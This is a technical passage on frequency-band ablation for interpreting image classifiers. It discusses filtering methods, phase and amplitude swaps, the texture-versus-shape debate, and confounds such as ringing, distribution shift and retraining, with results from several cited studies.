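If the awning's stripes repeat four times across the image, the sine waves that make up the pattern have 4, 12, 20 and so on cycles per image. The first holds 81% of the pattern's variance and the second 9%. Removing the octave from 4 to 8 cycles therefore deletes most of the contrast between the stripes, but their edges stay in place and remain almost as sharp. A classifier that finds the awning by its edges may not change its prediction, so a small drop in agreement isn't evidence that it ignores edges.

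A single band can contain many features. In an image 224 pixels wide, the band from 28 to 56 cycles per image width contains patterns that repeat every 4 to 8 pixels. These may include fur, wire mesh, small lettering and part of every sharp outline. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and can leave a faint grid that repeats every 8 pixels, so the grid falls in the same band. If removing the band changes the prediction, any of these features could be the reason.

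Removing a band deletes both the amplitude and the phase of its waves. Two classifiers can therefore have the same importance profile even if one responds to the amount of fine grain in an image and the other to where the fine detail lies.

An important band is a clue to which feature the classifier relies on. To test a feature that could explain the band's importance, the experimenter changes that feature directly. For example, if the candidate is the compression grid, adding the same grid to uncompressed images should shift predictions towards the classes whose training images had it.

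### Low frequencies in images of textures

It can be hard to name the image feature behind an important frequency band, as the results of Şirin and colleagues show. Their main experiments used four sets of images in which texture matters more than shape, and CIFAR-10 for comparison. The texture networks relied mainly on the lowest frequencies.

| Dataset | Content | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
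| SPIDER colorectal | Tissue under a microscope | 77,000 | 14 |
| TextileNet | Fabrics in photographs of clothing | 350,000 | 27 |
| GTOS | Ground surfaces, such as leaves and grass | 30,000 | 40 |
| TinyGenImages | Real and AI-generated images | 35,000 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Objects | 60,000 | 10 |

The discrete cosine transform arranges its coefficients in a square, with the zero frequency in the top left corner. Each step to the right adds half a cycle across the image, and each step down adds half a cycle down it. Şirin and colleagues removed one diagonal of this square at a time. The first diagonal contains only the zero frequency. The second contains two coefficients, one for a gradual change in brightness from left to right and one for a change from top to bottom. For an image 224 pixels wide, the square has 447 diagonals.

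They defined a diagonal's accuracy contribution as the drop in accuracy when that diagonal was removed. The contributions were heavily skewed towards the first few diagonals in all four texture datasets, and more so at lower resolution. When they reduced the ground images from 224 to 112 and then 56 pixels, the first diagonal's contribution rose from 28% to 41% and then 47%. For the tissue images, it rose from 24% to 33% and then 35%. They attributed this to the loss of high frequencies in smaller images, which concentrates the remaining information in the low frequencies.

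Energy alone should produce some skew. On a $1/f^2$ spectrum, the power in a diagonal is roughly inversely proportional to its distance from the corner. The hundredth diagonal after the zero frequency therefore holds about a hundredth of the power of the first, and removing it causes about a tenth of the root-mean-square error that removing the first does. Even a network equally sensitive to errors of the same size at every frequency would have a profile that falls steeply. Şirin and colleagues suggest that removing the middle and high frequencies does little harm because they hold little of an image's energy.

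Removing the zero frequency is an even more extreme case, because it sets the image's mean to zero. In the earlier example, the image has a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.25. If the preprocessing then subtracts 0.45 and divides by 0.25, every pixel reaches the network 1.8 standard deviations too dark. A large drop in accuracy may show only that the network can't cope with such dark images.

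The results on CIFAR-10 suggest that energy isn't the whole explanation. Photographs of objects also have much more power at low frequencies, yet the lowest 22 diagonals contributed about equally to accuracy, so a steep spectrum doesn't always produce a skewed profile. But the CIFAR-10 images are much smaller, and the texture images may have steeper spectra, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the skew is due to energy. Removing diagonals at equal distortion, as in the matched filters described earlier, would give a better estimate.

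The gain of up to 10% after retraining is evidence that doesn't depend on the size of these drops. Şirin and colleagues removed the lowest diagonals from both the training and test images for this test. The table gives average accuracy over six training settings for two of the combinations they tested. ViT-Small is a small vision transformer.

| Diagonals removed | Ground surfaces, ResNet-50 | Tissue, ViT-Small |
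|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 78.5% |
| First | 76.0% | 82.1% |
| First two | 75.4% | 82.1% |
| First four | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| First eight | 75.9% | 82.2% |

Almost all the improvement came from removing the first diagonal, which holds only the mean of each colour channel. So in these two cases, the harmful feature was probably the image's overall brightness and colour rather than any coarse shape. Brightness and colour can vary with the light or the camera even when the surface stays the same. Şirin and colleagues describe the low frequencies more broadly as background features, such as shading and camera effects.

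Şirin and colleagues narrowed the feature down a little by separating brightness from colour and removing the low frequencies from only one of them. Accuracy was lower than when they removed the low frequencies from both, so the networks could apparently use the low frequencies in either one as a shortcut.

For the fabric images, more than the mean seems to matter. A ResNet-50 was most accurate on them with 17 diagonals removed, which cover all frequencies up to 8 cycles per image but only 0.3% of the coefficients. Many of these images show people wearing the clothes, so the low frequencies also contain the background and the shape of the body. The two vision transformers tested on this dataset became less accurate without these frequencies.

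After retraining, the importance profiles were more balanced. Şirin and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks had learned finer features, but part of the change comes from the filter itself. With the first 17 diagonals removed, the strongest remaining diagonal has only about twice the power of the one 17 places further on, so differences in energy skew the profiles much less.

Şirin and colleagues also tested the networks on altered images. Fog, which mostly adds low-frequency variation, lowered the accuracy of the ordinary networks by as much as 70%. Training without the low frequencies raised accuracy on foggy images by up to 40%. But they also filtered the foggy test images, which removed part of the fog, so the gain came from both a change in what the network learned and cleaner test images. Results were mixed on images with Gaussian blur, which mostly affects high frequencies,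 because the retrained networks depended more on the detail that blurring removes.

A more realistic test used photographs of animals, plants and other subjects against different backgrounds, such as grass, rock and water. When networks were trained on four backgrounds and tested on a fifth, training without the low frequencies raised accuracy by 8% in one combination and 4% in another. On the two test sets of galaxies and satellite images, whose profiles were also skewed, removing the low frequencies reduced ordinary accuracy by about 1% but raised accuracy on corrupted images by 3% to 7%. A skewed profile alone therefore doesn't mean that a network would learn better without the low frequencies.

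### Transplanting a band into another image

*Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, the study of image generators mentioned earlier, is a good template for a follow-up experiment because it adds the suspected signal to images that lacked it. Its classifier divides an image into 64-by-64-pixel patches, scores each patch for each of 25 generators and averages the scores. It identified the correct generator for 98.9% of the test images, compared with 4% for guessing.

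The researchers first removed larger and larger parts of the frequency range with a Butterworth filter, which fades frequencies out gradually instead of cutting them off at a sharp boundary. They repeated the test on a second network, trained partly on compressed, blurred and resized images.

| Frequencies removed | Ordinary training | Training with degraded images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 98.0% |
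| Lower half of the range | 46.1% | 27.6% |
| Upper half of the range | 13.8% | 83.3% |

The ordinary network depended much more on the upper half, although removing the lower half also cut its accuracy by more than half. The second network depended more on the lower half. Compression and blur weaken high frequencies, so its training favoured lower-frequency signals. It still used high frequencies when they were available, since removing just the top tenth of the range lowered its accuracy by 14.5 percentage points.

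Filtering doesn't show what the ordinary network finds in the high frequencies. They contain fine texture, but also the sharp parts of outlines, and a generator could have a recognisable way of drawing eyes or leaves. To test this, the researchers took the low frequencies of a host image $x_h$ and added the high frequencies of a generated donor image $x_d$:

$$\tilde x=\mathrm{LPF}(x_h)+\alpha\,\mathrm{HPF}(x_d).$$

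The filter LPF keeps frequencies below 0.25 cycles per pixel, half the highest frequency along each axis, and HPF keeps those above it. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the transplanted signal. The hosts were real photographs, images from other generators and a flat grey field.

As $\alpha$ increased, the classifier predicted the donor's generator more often for all three kinds of host. The grey field is the most informative host because it has no objects or texture. In images from other generators, the transplanted signal increasingly displaced the host's own. The classifier had no class for real photographs and had to assign even unaltered ones to a generator, so the relevant evidence is the shift towards the donor's generator.

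As a control, the researchers shuffled 8 by 8 pixel blocks of the donor's high-frequency layer, which destroys any outline much longer than 8 pixels but leaves the texture inside each block intact. Shuffling weakened the shift towards the donor but did not remove it. In one example, with Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the donor, the classifier chose the donor for all three hosts at $\alpha=1$, with or without shuffling. At low strength, it attributed the signal to a different generator, PixArt-Σ.

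The control therefore suggests that the classifier relies on local texture rather than large-scale drawing style. The weaker effect after shuffling could mean that part of the signal extends over more than 8 pixels, or that the new boundaries between blocks interfere with it. Another test suggests that boundaries can interfere. When the researchers shuffled blocks of the complete image within each 64-pixel patch, accuracy was 98.1% with 32-pixel blocks but close to chance with 8-pixel blocks. However, the complete image contains large differences in brightness, so shuffling it creates much stronger false edges than shuffling the high-frequency layer alone.

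Rearranging 32-pixel blocks also had little effect on the second network, whose accuracy was 94.8%. It therefore relied on lower frequencies because it used a coarser local texture than the first network did, not because it used the objects in the picture.

The texture could come from the generator's parameters or from settings such as the number of steps used to produce an image. The test set can't distinguish these because each generator used one fixed configuration. Moving a donor's low frequencies into a host would be a useful further control, since the ordinary network's predictions should follow them much less.

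### The dispute over texture and shape

The best-known argument about which features image classifiers use began with a different kind of hybrid image. Geirhos and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the visual patterns of another. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tended to classify these images by texture, while people tended to classify them by shape.

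Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, describe the test in detail. It has 1,280 images from 16 categories, made from 160 images that supply shapes and 48 that supply textures. If $n_s$ predictions match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, the shape bias is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

The formula leaves out every prediction that matches neither the shape nor the texture. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could choose from all their classes, they recognised on average only 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures in these images, so the bias score describes a minority of their predictions.

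Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) made further objections in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. Style transfer also carried over colour and pieces of outline from the image that supplied the texture. It spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gave the network more texture to use. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking small silhouettes of the categories, which may have encouraged them to attend to shape.

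More fundamentally, a conflict between two features measures which one wins. A network may follow the texture when texture and shape disagree, yet lose little accuracy on an ordinary photograph without texture. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one feature at a time, as band removal does, using 800 photographs from 16 categories:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
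- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
- To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations but largely preserves strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

The table gives the remaining accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original images. The people saw each image for a fifth of a second. The second ResNet-50 has the same architecture as the first but a more modern training procedure.

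| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that the networks relied mainly on local shape, because disrupting it harmed performance by far the most. The difference between the two ResNet-50 networks also shows that training strongly affects this reliance. Medical networks depended more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture.

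The comparison between features is less reliable than the comparison between observers. Shuffling 36 pieces may damage an image more than smoothing does, and it adds false edges between the pieces. Most of the photographs were also ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Such predictions can stay the same after a fairly strong change to the image, so the percentages may be higher than they would be for ordinary photographs.

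Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to match the damage. They described every image by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements, independent of the networks under test, and calculated how well these measurements separated the 16 categories. Their measure of separation, $J$, is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by a filter is

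$$1-\frac{J_{\text{filtered}}}{J_{\text{original}}},$$

which is 0 if the categories are as easy to separate as before. To weaken texture they used Gaussian blur, and to disrupt shape they bent the image as if it were printed on a rubber sheet. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring. Jiang and colleagues concluded that these networks relied more on texture than on shape.

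Besides matching the damage, they changed the operations. In their preliminary test, which used one fixed strength for each operation and no matching, four of the five networks already lost more accuracy from blurring than from bending. A ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy after blurring and 72% after bending. The choice of operations therefore explains at least part of the disagreement with Burgert and colleagues.

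Blurring is also a poor test of reliance on texture alone, because it removes some shape information too. In measurements by Burgert and colleagues, Gaussian blur reduced an index of texture to 35% of its original value and an index of shape to 66%. Their bilateral filter left 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape. A network that relies on fine outlines would lose more accuracy under the blur, and this loss would look like reliance on texture.

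The hand-designed measurements behind the damage score record where patterns lie in the image, so bending can lower the score even when the object is still easy to recognise. Matching on this score would then pair a mild bend with a strong blur. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the operations, the dataset and the measurements used for matching.

Kim and colleagues instead built a new test from separate images of shape and texture. They chose ten classes with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. A ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the older images. Their score includes near misses because it uses how highly the network ranks the correct class. But they chose classes that one feature identifies clearly, and a typical class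 may depend on both.

The evidence no longer supports a general claim that convolutional networks recognise objects by texture and ignore shape. It is less clear whether shape or texture matters more in ordinary photographs, partly because each study defines the two by how it removes them.

Band removal can't show whether a classifier relies on texture or shape either, since the two share the same frequencies. Gaussian blur weakens frequencies more the higher they are, so a drop in accuracy after blurring reflects sensitivity to high frequencies, though researchers have described it as reliance on a feature. Band removal adds information about scale. It could show, for example, whether blurring lowers accuracy by removing patterns a few pixels wide or coarser ones.

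Combining band removal with shuffling would be more informative. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on complete photographs and 60% on shuffled ones, and removing the band from 28 to 56 cycles lowers these to 70% and 40%. Accuracy falls by 20 points whether or not the pieces are in order, which suggests that the classifier uses the band to detect local texture or small parts of objects. If removing the band lowered accuracy only on complete photographs, the classifier would more likely be using it to follow outlines from one piece to the next. The false edges between shuffled pieces fall partly in the same band, so it would be best to remove the band before shuffling.

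### Swapping amplitude and phase

Hybrid images can also separate amplitude from phase, which band removal deletes together. In an early demonstration, Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979) rebuilt a picture from its phases alone, giving every wave the same amplitude. The result often looked like the original with its low frequencies removed and some noise added, because equal amplitudes greatly strengthen the high frequencies, which are weak in a photograph. Rebuilt from its amplitudes alone, the picture would be unrecognisable, like the Monroe photograph in Nayar's lecture.

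In *The Importance of Phase in Signals* (1981), Oppenheim and Lim reviewed such results for images, speech and crystal structures. Under various conditions, such as when the signal has finite length, the phases alone are enough to recover the signal except for its overall scale. They also combined the amplitudes of each of two photographs with the phases of the other. Each resulting image looks like a noisy version of the photograph that supplied its phases.

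An edge forms where waves of many frequencies line up, and their phases determine where that happens. Amplitudes determine how similar pixels a given distance apart tend to be, which is often enough to describe a regular texture. *Amplitude swapping*, a software demonstration of the experiment, notes that amplitude can dominate for textures with most of their strength in a few frequencies.

The swap also favours phase because photographs have similar amplitude spectra, so exchanging their amplitudes changes the images less than exchanging their phases. If the coefficients of two images vary like random noise with the same average spectrum, the squared error between a hybrid and the image that supplied its phases is less than a quarter of the error between the hybrid and the image that supplied its amplitudes. Phase matters for recognition, but judging the hybrids by eye exaggerates how much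 more it matters than amplitude, unless the two changes are equally large.

*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) used phase swaps to follow a two-layer network as it learned to distinguish small patches of cotton from patches of lace. Early in training, the network did about equally well on normal test patches and on patches with phases from the other class, so it was using only amplitude. Later, its performance on the swapped patches got worse, which means it had started to use phase too, even though both classes were textures.

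Yıldırım (2026), in *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, repeated the original swap on trained classifiers, using 2,488 pairs of photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. When the swap was made in the pixels, only about 14% of the predictions matched the photograph that supplied the phases, which is the one people usually recognise. This is weak evidence that the networks relied on amplitude, because the hybrids are noisy and unlike the training images, and a prediction that doesn't match the photograph that supplied the phases may not match the one that supplied the amplitudes either.

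Yıldırım then made the same exchange inside the networks. Each layer turns an image into a large set of numbers, called activations. For images $A$ and $B$, the altered activations were

$$\tilde h_A=|h_A|\,\phi(h_B),$$

where $|h_A|$ is the size of each activation for $A$ and $\phi(h_B)$ is the phase of the corresponding activation for $B$. An ordinary real number has no angle, so its "phase" is just its sign, plus or minus. The network then continued from the altered layer to a prediction.

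By the last block of layers, the prediction matched the image that supplied the phases or signs in 91% of cases for a vision transformer, 88% for a ResNet-50, and 76% and 75% for two networks that use Fourier transforms internally. In those two, Yıldırım also replaced the size of each activation with its average over many images, which left accuracy close to the original 78%. Randomising the phases instead, in the network with complex activations, reduced accuracy to about 2%.

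The ResNet-50 applies a ReLU after each block, which sets negative activations to zero, so exchanging signs after the ReLU has no effect. The 88% figure comes from exchanging them just before it. After the ReLU, the sizes carry the information instead, and replacing them with averages reduced accuracy almost to chance. Just before the final layer, the network averages each channel over the whole image, which keeps only the channel's zero frequency. Exchanging that one coefficient in every channel made 93% of predictions follow the other image.

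These results show more about how networks represent an image internally than about which image features they use. The sign of an activation in a late layer isn't the position of an edge in the picture. Geometry also gives a simple reason for predictions to follow the signs. If two sets of activations are unrelated and normally distributed around zero, the hybrid has a cosine similarity of about 0.64 with the set that supplied the signs and about 0 with the other. Cosine similarity is 1 for sets that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Yıldırım measured 0.7 to 0.8 and argues that the change of prediction is the real evidence, since the hybrid is still far from identical to the other image's activations. Even so, a final layer that adds up weighted activations would tend to choose the class of the set that the hybrid resembles more.

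Phase randomization is more useful for frequency-band ablation when it is limited to one band. The experimenter gives each wave in the band a random phase, with opposite phases for its two Fourier coefficients so that the pixel values stay real. The amplitudes don't change, so the image keeps the same amount of detail at that scale but loses the arrangement of that detail. Comparing the results with those from deleting the band and from shuffling pieces of the image can separate several explanations for why the band matters.

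| What the classifier might use | Delete the band | Randomise its phases | Shuffle large pieces of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| The amount of fine grain | Prediction changes | Prediction mostly stays | Prediction mostly stays |
| A small, sharp detail, such as a logo | Prediction changes | Prediction changes | Prediction stays if the detail fits in one piece |
| A long outline visible mainly in this band | Prediction changes | Prediction changes | Prediction changes |

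The three operations do different amounts of damage to the image. Random phases cause on average twice the squared error of deleting the band, because they remove the original waves and add misplaced ones of the same strength. If deletion changes 30% of the predictions and random phases change only 5%, the amount of damage can't explain the difference, and the classifier probably uses the strength of the band. If random phases change more predictions than deletion, the classifier may use the arrangement of the waves, but the misplaced waves may also have disrupted its predictions.

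## When the filtered image itself misleads the classifier

A filtered image differs from the images a classifier was trained on, so a changed prediction has two possible causes. The filter may have removed a feature the classifier uses, or the classifier may respond badly to an unfamiliar kind of image. The second cause is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the training images and the test images.

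Distribution shift can sharply reduce accuracy even when no information is missing. Subramanian and colleagues tested 76 networks that all classified more than half of the test photographs correctly when preprocessing shifted and rescaled the pixel values. When they skipped that step, only 20 of the networks still did. The step is exactly reversible, so skipping it removed no information from the photographs.

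### Ripples, clipped pixels and lost contrast

The waves that make up a sharp edge cancel each other's ripples everywhere except at the edge. If a mask deletes every wave above some cut-off frequency, the remaining ripples no longer cancel, and faint stripes, called ringing, appear on both sides of the edge. At a long straight edge between a dark and a light area, an abrupt cut-off makes the light side too bright by about 9% of the difference between the two areas. A dip of 5% and a second peak of 3% follow. With a cut-off of 28 cycles in an image 224 pixels wide, the peaks are 8 pixels apart, and a classifier might respond to them as it would to a texture.

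Ringing also appears along the borders of the image. The Fourier transform treats an image as if it repeated endlessly, so in a landscape photo, the bright sky at the top meets the dark ground at the bottom, and this join acts as a sharp edge.

*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) filters separate blocks of 8 by 8 pixels with a cosine transform, which avoids ripples that spread across the image. This method is less suitable for frequency-band ablation. The slowest wave in a block completes half a cycle in 8 pixels, or 14 cycles across a 224-pixel image, so the filter can't separate frequencies below that. Filtering may also leave neighbouring blocks mismatched where they meet.

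Ringing can push pixels outside the permitted range, and clipping them restores a little of the deleted band. For example, the overshoot at an edge that runs from 0.04 to 0.96 reaches about 1.04. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*, had the same problem confining adversarial changes to one band. Clipping and another nonlinear step spread part of each change to other frequencies, so they added a version of the attack without these steps.

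Lowering the contrast of every image beforehand leaves room for the overshoot, but it is also a distribution shift. Subramanian and colleagues report in their supplement that they could not test 12 of their 88 networks because these classified fewer than half of the grey, low-contrast photographs correctly. Most of the others lost little accuracy.

Deleting a band also lowers the picture's contrast. In the earlier example, removing a band with a fifth of the variance reduces the standard deviation by 11%. To test whether this alone changes predictions, an experimenter can keep all the bands and multiply each pixel's difference from the mean by 0.89. If few predictions change, lost contrast doesn't explain the effect of deleting the band.

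Many networks also rescale the values between their layers. Convolutional networks usually do this with batch normalisation, which subtracts a stored mean from each channel and divides by a stored standard deviation, both collected during training. Suppose a channel that responds to fine detail has a standard deviation of 2 on ordinary photographs but only 0.2 once the high frequencies are removed. The layer still divides by 2, so the next layer receives values with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1. If the channel's mean has also shifted, every filtered image gets the same unwanted offset, which can push very different images towards one class.

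An experimenter can recalculate the stored means and standard deviations on filtered images without changing the learned weights. If accuracy recovers, much of the loss came from outdated statistics. Transformers mostly use layer normalisation, which computes fresh statistics for each input, so deleting one band can make the signals from the others stronger.

### Hard, Gaussian and Butterworth filters

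A hard filter keeps or deletes each wave completely. Gaussian and Butterworth filters weaken waves gradually, which reduces ringing. For filters that keep the low frequencies, the share of the amplitude that remains at frequency $f$ is

$$H_{\text{Gauss}}(f)=2^{-(f/f_c)^2},\qquad H_{\text{Butter}}(f)=\frac{1}{1+(f/f_c)^{2n}}.$$

Both filters halve the amplitude at the cut-off $f_c$. The number $n$ sets how steeply the Butterworth filter falls.

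| Filter | Amplitude left at half the cut-off | Amplitude left at twice the cut-off | Overshoot at a sharp edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 100% | 0% | 9% |
| Butterworth, $n=2$ | 94% | 6% | 3% |
| Gaussian | 84% | 6% | None |

A Butterworth filter with a larger $n$ separates the frequencies more cleanly but rings more. The Gaussian filter doesn't ring at all, but it weakens waves it should keep and leaves some of those it should delete, which a classifier may still be able to use.

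Earlier studies used Gaussian blur to make networks rely on low frequencies and found that the networks resisted adversarial attacks better. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* points out that the blur may have left much of the middle-frequency content in place, so the improvement could have come from either the low or the middle frequencies.

A good compromise for band removal is to use overlapping bands, with masks that fade gradually and add up to 1 at every frequency. Comparing results from hard and gradual edges shows how much the edges matter. Both versions need to distort the image by the same amount, because a gradual filter that removes less of the image should also change fewer predictions.

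### What to put in place of the deleted waves

Experimenters usually set the removed Fourier coefficients to zero. Researchers who cover patches of an image often fill them with the dataset's average colour, but averaging Fourier coefficients across a dataset gives roughly zero, except at zero frequency and perhaps a few of the lowest frequencies, because phases differ between photographs and the coefficients cancel. Amplitudes don't cancel, but an experimenter who fills a band with average amplitudes must still choose the phases.

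The table compares four options. The errors assume that coefficients vary like random noise with the same average power in every image.

| Fill | What the band then contains | Squared error relative to zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Nothing | 1 |
| Average amplitudes, original phases | Most of the original arrangement of detail | 0.2 |
| Average amplitudes, random phases | Noise of roughly normal strength | 1.8 |
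| Another image's coefficients | Natural detail from the wrong picture | 2 |

Replacing a band's amplitudes with average ones while keeping the original phases leaves most edges visible, so a small drop in agreement is weak evidence about whether the classifier relies on the band. Filling the band with noise or another image's coefficients keeps contrast and the network's internal statistics closer to normal, but it adds misleading detail. For example, fine detail from a zebra may push the classifier toward "zebra" when added to a photograph of a ship.

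Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much different fills disrupt a classifier. They replaced patches of ImageNet photographs, not frequency bands. Their measure is the reference-out-of-model-scope score, or R-OMS. For an image $x$ with a random set of patches $S$ left intact, it is

$$\text{R-OMS}(x,S)=q\big(\hat y(x)\mid x^{S}\big),$$

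the probability that the classifier still gives to its original prediction. They averaged this over many random sets, from nearly complete images to fully covered ones. A high score means that the fill disrupts the classifier little.

The score tracks the original class because a classifier can assign high confidence to a wrong class, such as "checkerboard" for a photograph with scattered squares covered.

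Blücher and colleagues compared five fills: the dataset's mean colour, pieces of other training images, colours taken from the same image, simple inpainting from the surrounding pixels, and inpainting by a diffusion model, which generates realistic images. The diffusion model gave the highest scores. Pieces of other training images did badly because they contradicted the rest of the picture, even though each piece was natural. Filling a band with another image's coefficients could cause the same problem.

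The choice of fill affected the score more than the number or shape of the patches or the choice of network, though the network still mattered. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern procedure stayed confident when patches of plain mean colour covered much of the image, while one with standard training did not. How odd an image looks to a person therefore poorly predicts how much it disrupts a network.

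R-OMS is useful for choosing a fill, but for a particular band it can't distinguish confusion from lost evidence. Like an ablation experiment, it measures the fall in the original class's probability, whatever the cause. A fill can also score well because it restores the removed evidence. Combining average amplitudes with the original phases would do this, and a diffusion model can redraw a missing part of an object from what remains.

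Blücher and colleagues also ranked several explanation methods under 40 combinations of fill, patch number and network. Covering the patches that each method scored as most important first produced 17 different rankings, and covering the least important first produced 23. Ranking the methods by the difference between the two results reduced the number of rankings to seven, because disruption common to both largely cancels. The same procedure could test a ranking of frequency bands, by removing them once from the most important down and once from the least important up.

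### Retraining on filtered images

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a stricter remedy called remove and retrain. The experimenter removes the supposedly important features from the training and test images, then trains the network again. Because the new network is trained on altered images, the altered test images are no longer unfamiliar to it. But it can also learn from evidence that the original network ignored, so its accuracy doesn't measure how much the original network relied on the removed features.

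Zhang and colleagues made this comparison on ImageNet with MobileNetV1, a small convolutional network, using hard filters on images 224 pixels wide. They tested one ordinary network on all the filtered images and trained a new network from scratch for each filter.

| Frequencies kept (cycles per image) | Accuracy of the ordinary network | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 145 | 73.2% | 73.2% |
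| 0 to 25 | 29.3% | 66.5% |
| 0 to 10 | 4.6% | 52.0% |
| 15 and above | 19.9% | 71.5% |
| 25 and above | 4.3% | 70.6% |
| 90 to 105 | 0.2% | 56.2% |

Without the frequencies below 15 cycles, the ordinary network lost 53 points and the retrained one lost less than two. The task hardly requires these frequencies, yet the ordinary network failed on most images without them. It may have relied on coarse shapes and colours, or removing the frequencies may have changed the images so much that it couldn't use the remaining detail. Retraining can't show which explanation is right, because it produces a different network.

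On images containing only the band from 90 to 105 cycles, the ordinary network's accuracy was barely above the 0.1% expected from guessing, although the band holds enough information for 56% accuracy. Here too, the low accuracy doesn't prove that the network ignores the band when the rest of the image is present.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that low frequencies matter more because the network is biased towards them than because of the information they hold. They also found that most classes were about equally easy to recognise from any band, which suggests that the bands are largely redundant.

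Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that redundancy also distorts the results of remove and retrain. Even if an explanation correctly identifies the features the original network used, the retrained network can still do well with substitutes. A second distortion comes from features that count against the correct class. If the experimenter removes the features with the highest scores first, those with negative scores stay, and a retrained network can learn to use them as evidence for the class. The same could happen with a frequency band whose removal raises the score of the correct class.

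On three small datasets, Cai and colleagues removed 90% of the features and retrained. All three explanation methods they tested looked worse than a random ranking of the features. When they instead kept only the 10% of features with the highest scores, integrated gradients, which they expected to be best on theoretical grounds, came first on every dataset. The theory makes that ranking of the methods plausible, but the true ranking is unknown.

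The fastest version freezes the network and retrains only the final layer, which turns its internal features into class scores. This takes a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, so it is about 100 times faster than full retraining. The result also stays closer to the original network because the frozen layers can't learn to extract new features from the filtered images, though the new final layer can still use features that the old one ignored.

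*Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (Bensaid, Ben Ayed et al., 2026) uses a similar design to compare four image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with text. The researchers kept only frequencies of at least 32 cycles per image, trained a linear classifier on each encoder's features using 16 filtered images per class, and tested it on filtered images. The results are averaged over 11 datasets.

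| Encoder | Accuracy from high frequencies | Share of accuracy on complete images |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 56.1% | 65% |
| DINOv2 | 49.5% | 60% |
| SigLIP | 44.7% | 54% |
| CLIP | 36.7% | 49% |

Bensaid and colleagues infer that the encoders trained with text carry less fine visual information. This fits their finding that adding DINOv3's features to SigLIP's helped most on a dataset of aircraft models, which often differ only in small details. But as far as the comparison shows, none of the encoders was regularly trained on images without low frequencies, and some may cope better with such images than others. The test measures how much class information an encoder's features still hold after filtering, which depends both on how much fine detail the encoder captures and on how well it copes with filtered images.

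Another option is to include filtered images in the original training, as Jo and Bengio did when they trained on three versions of their data. The ablation test then uses a kind of image the classifier was trained on, but this training may change which bands it relies on. *Target-Agnostic Calibration* also found that low-pass filtering in training can make a classifier underconfident on ordinary images. Smaller margins would make its predictions easier to change by removing any band.

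### Adding noise instead of removing a band

Noise can cover the detail in a band without deleting it. Subramanian and colleagues used this method, called critical-band masking, to compare 14 people with 76 networks. Both sorted grey photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. The noise was in one of seven octaves and at one of four strengths, with standard deviations from 0.02 to 0.16 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Including the noiseless images, there were 29 conditions, spread over 1,100 photographs. The people took part online with no time limit.

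The researchers turned the threshold for each octave into a level from 0, if even the strongest noise didn't reduce accuracy to 50%, to 4, if the weakest noise did. They then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the seven levels:

$$g(k)=A\,e^{-(k-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)},$$

where $k$ counts octaves upwards from 1.75 cycles per image. The curve describes the observer's channel, the range of frequencies in which noise disrupts recognition. Its width at half its height is $2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4}$ octaves.

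The human channel was 1.0 octave wide, centred at about 40 cycles per image. The networks' channels were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, so the networks failed when noise was added at many frequencies where it hardly affected people.

These widths are less certain than the figures suggest. The human curve rises noticeably above zero in only two of the seven octaves, so the data determine its width only roughly. Fitting each person separately gave an average width of 1.43 octaves instead of 1.0, and the narrowest network channel is only 1.6 times as wide as that. Each network condition had about 31 images, which gives a standard error of 9 percentage points near 50% accuracy. The levels are also so coarse that ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and a different architecture, DarkNet-53, have identical curves.

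Subramanian and colleagues then found that networks with narrower channels had a stronger shape bias. Channel width alone explained 29% of the variation in shape bias among the 76 networks, and width, centre and peak sensitivity together explained 51%.

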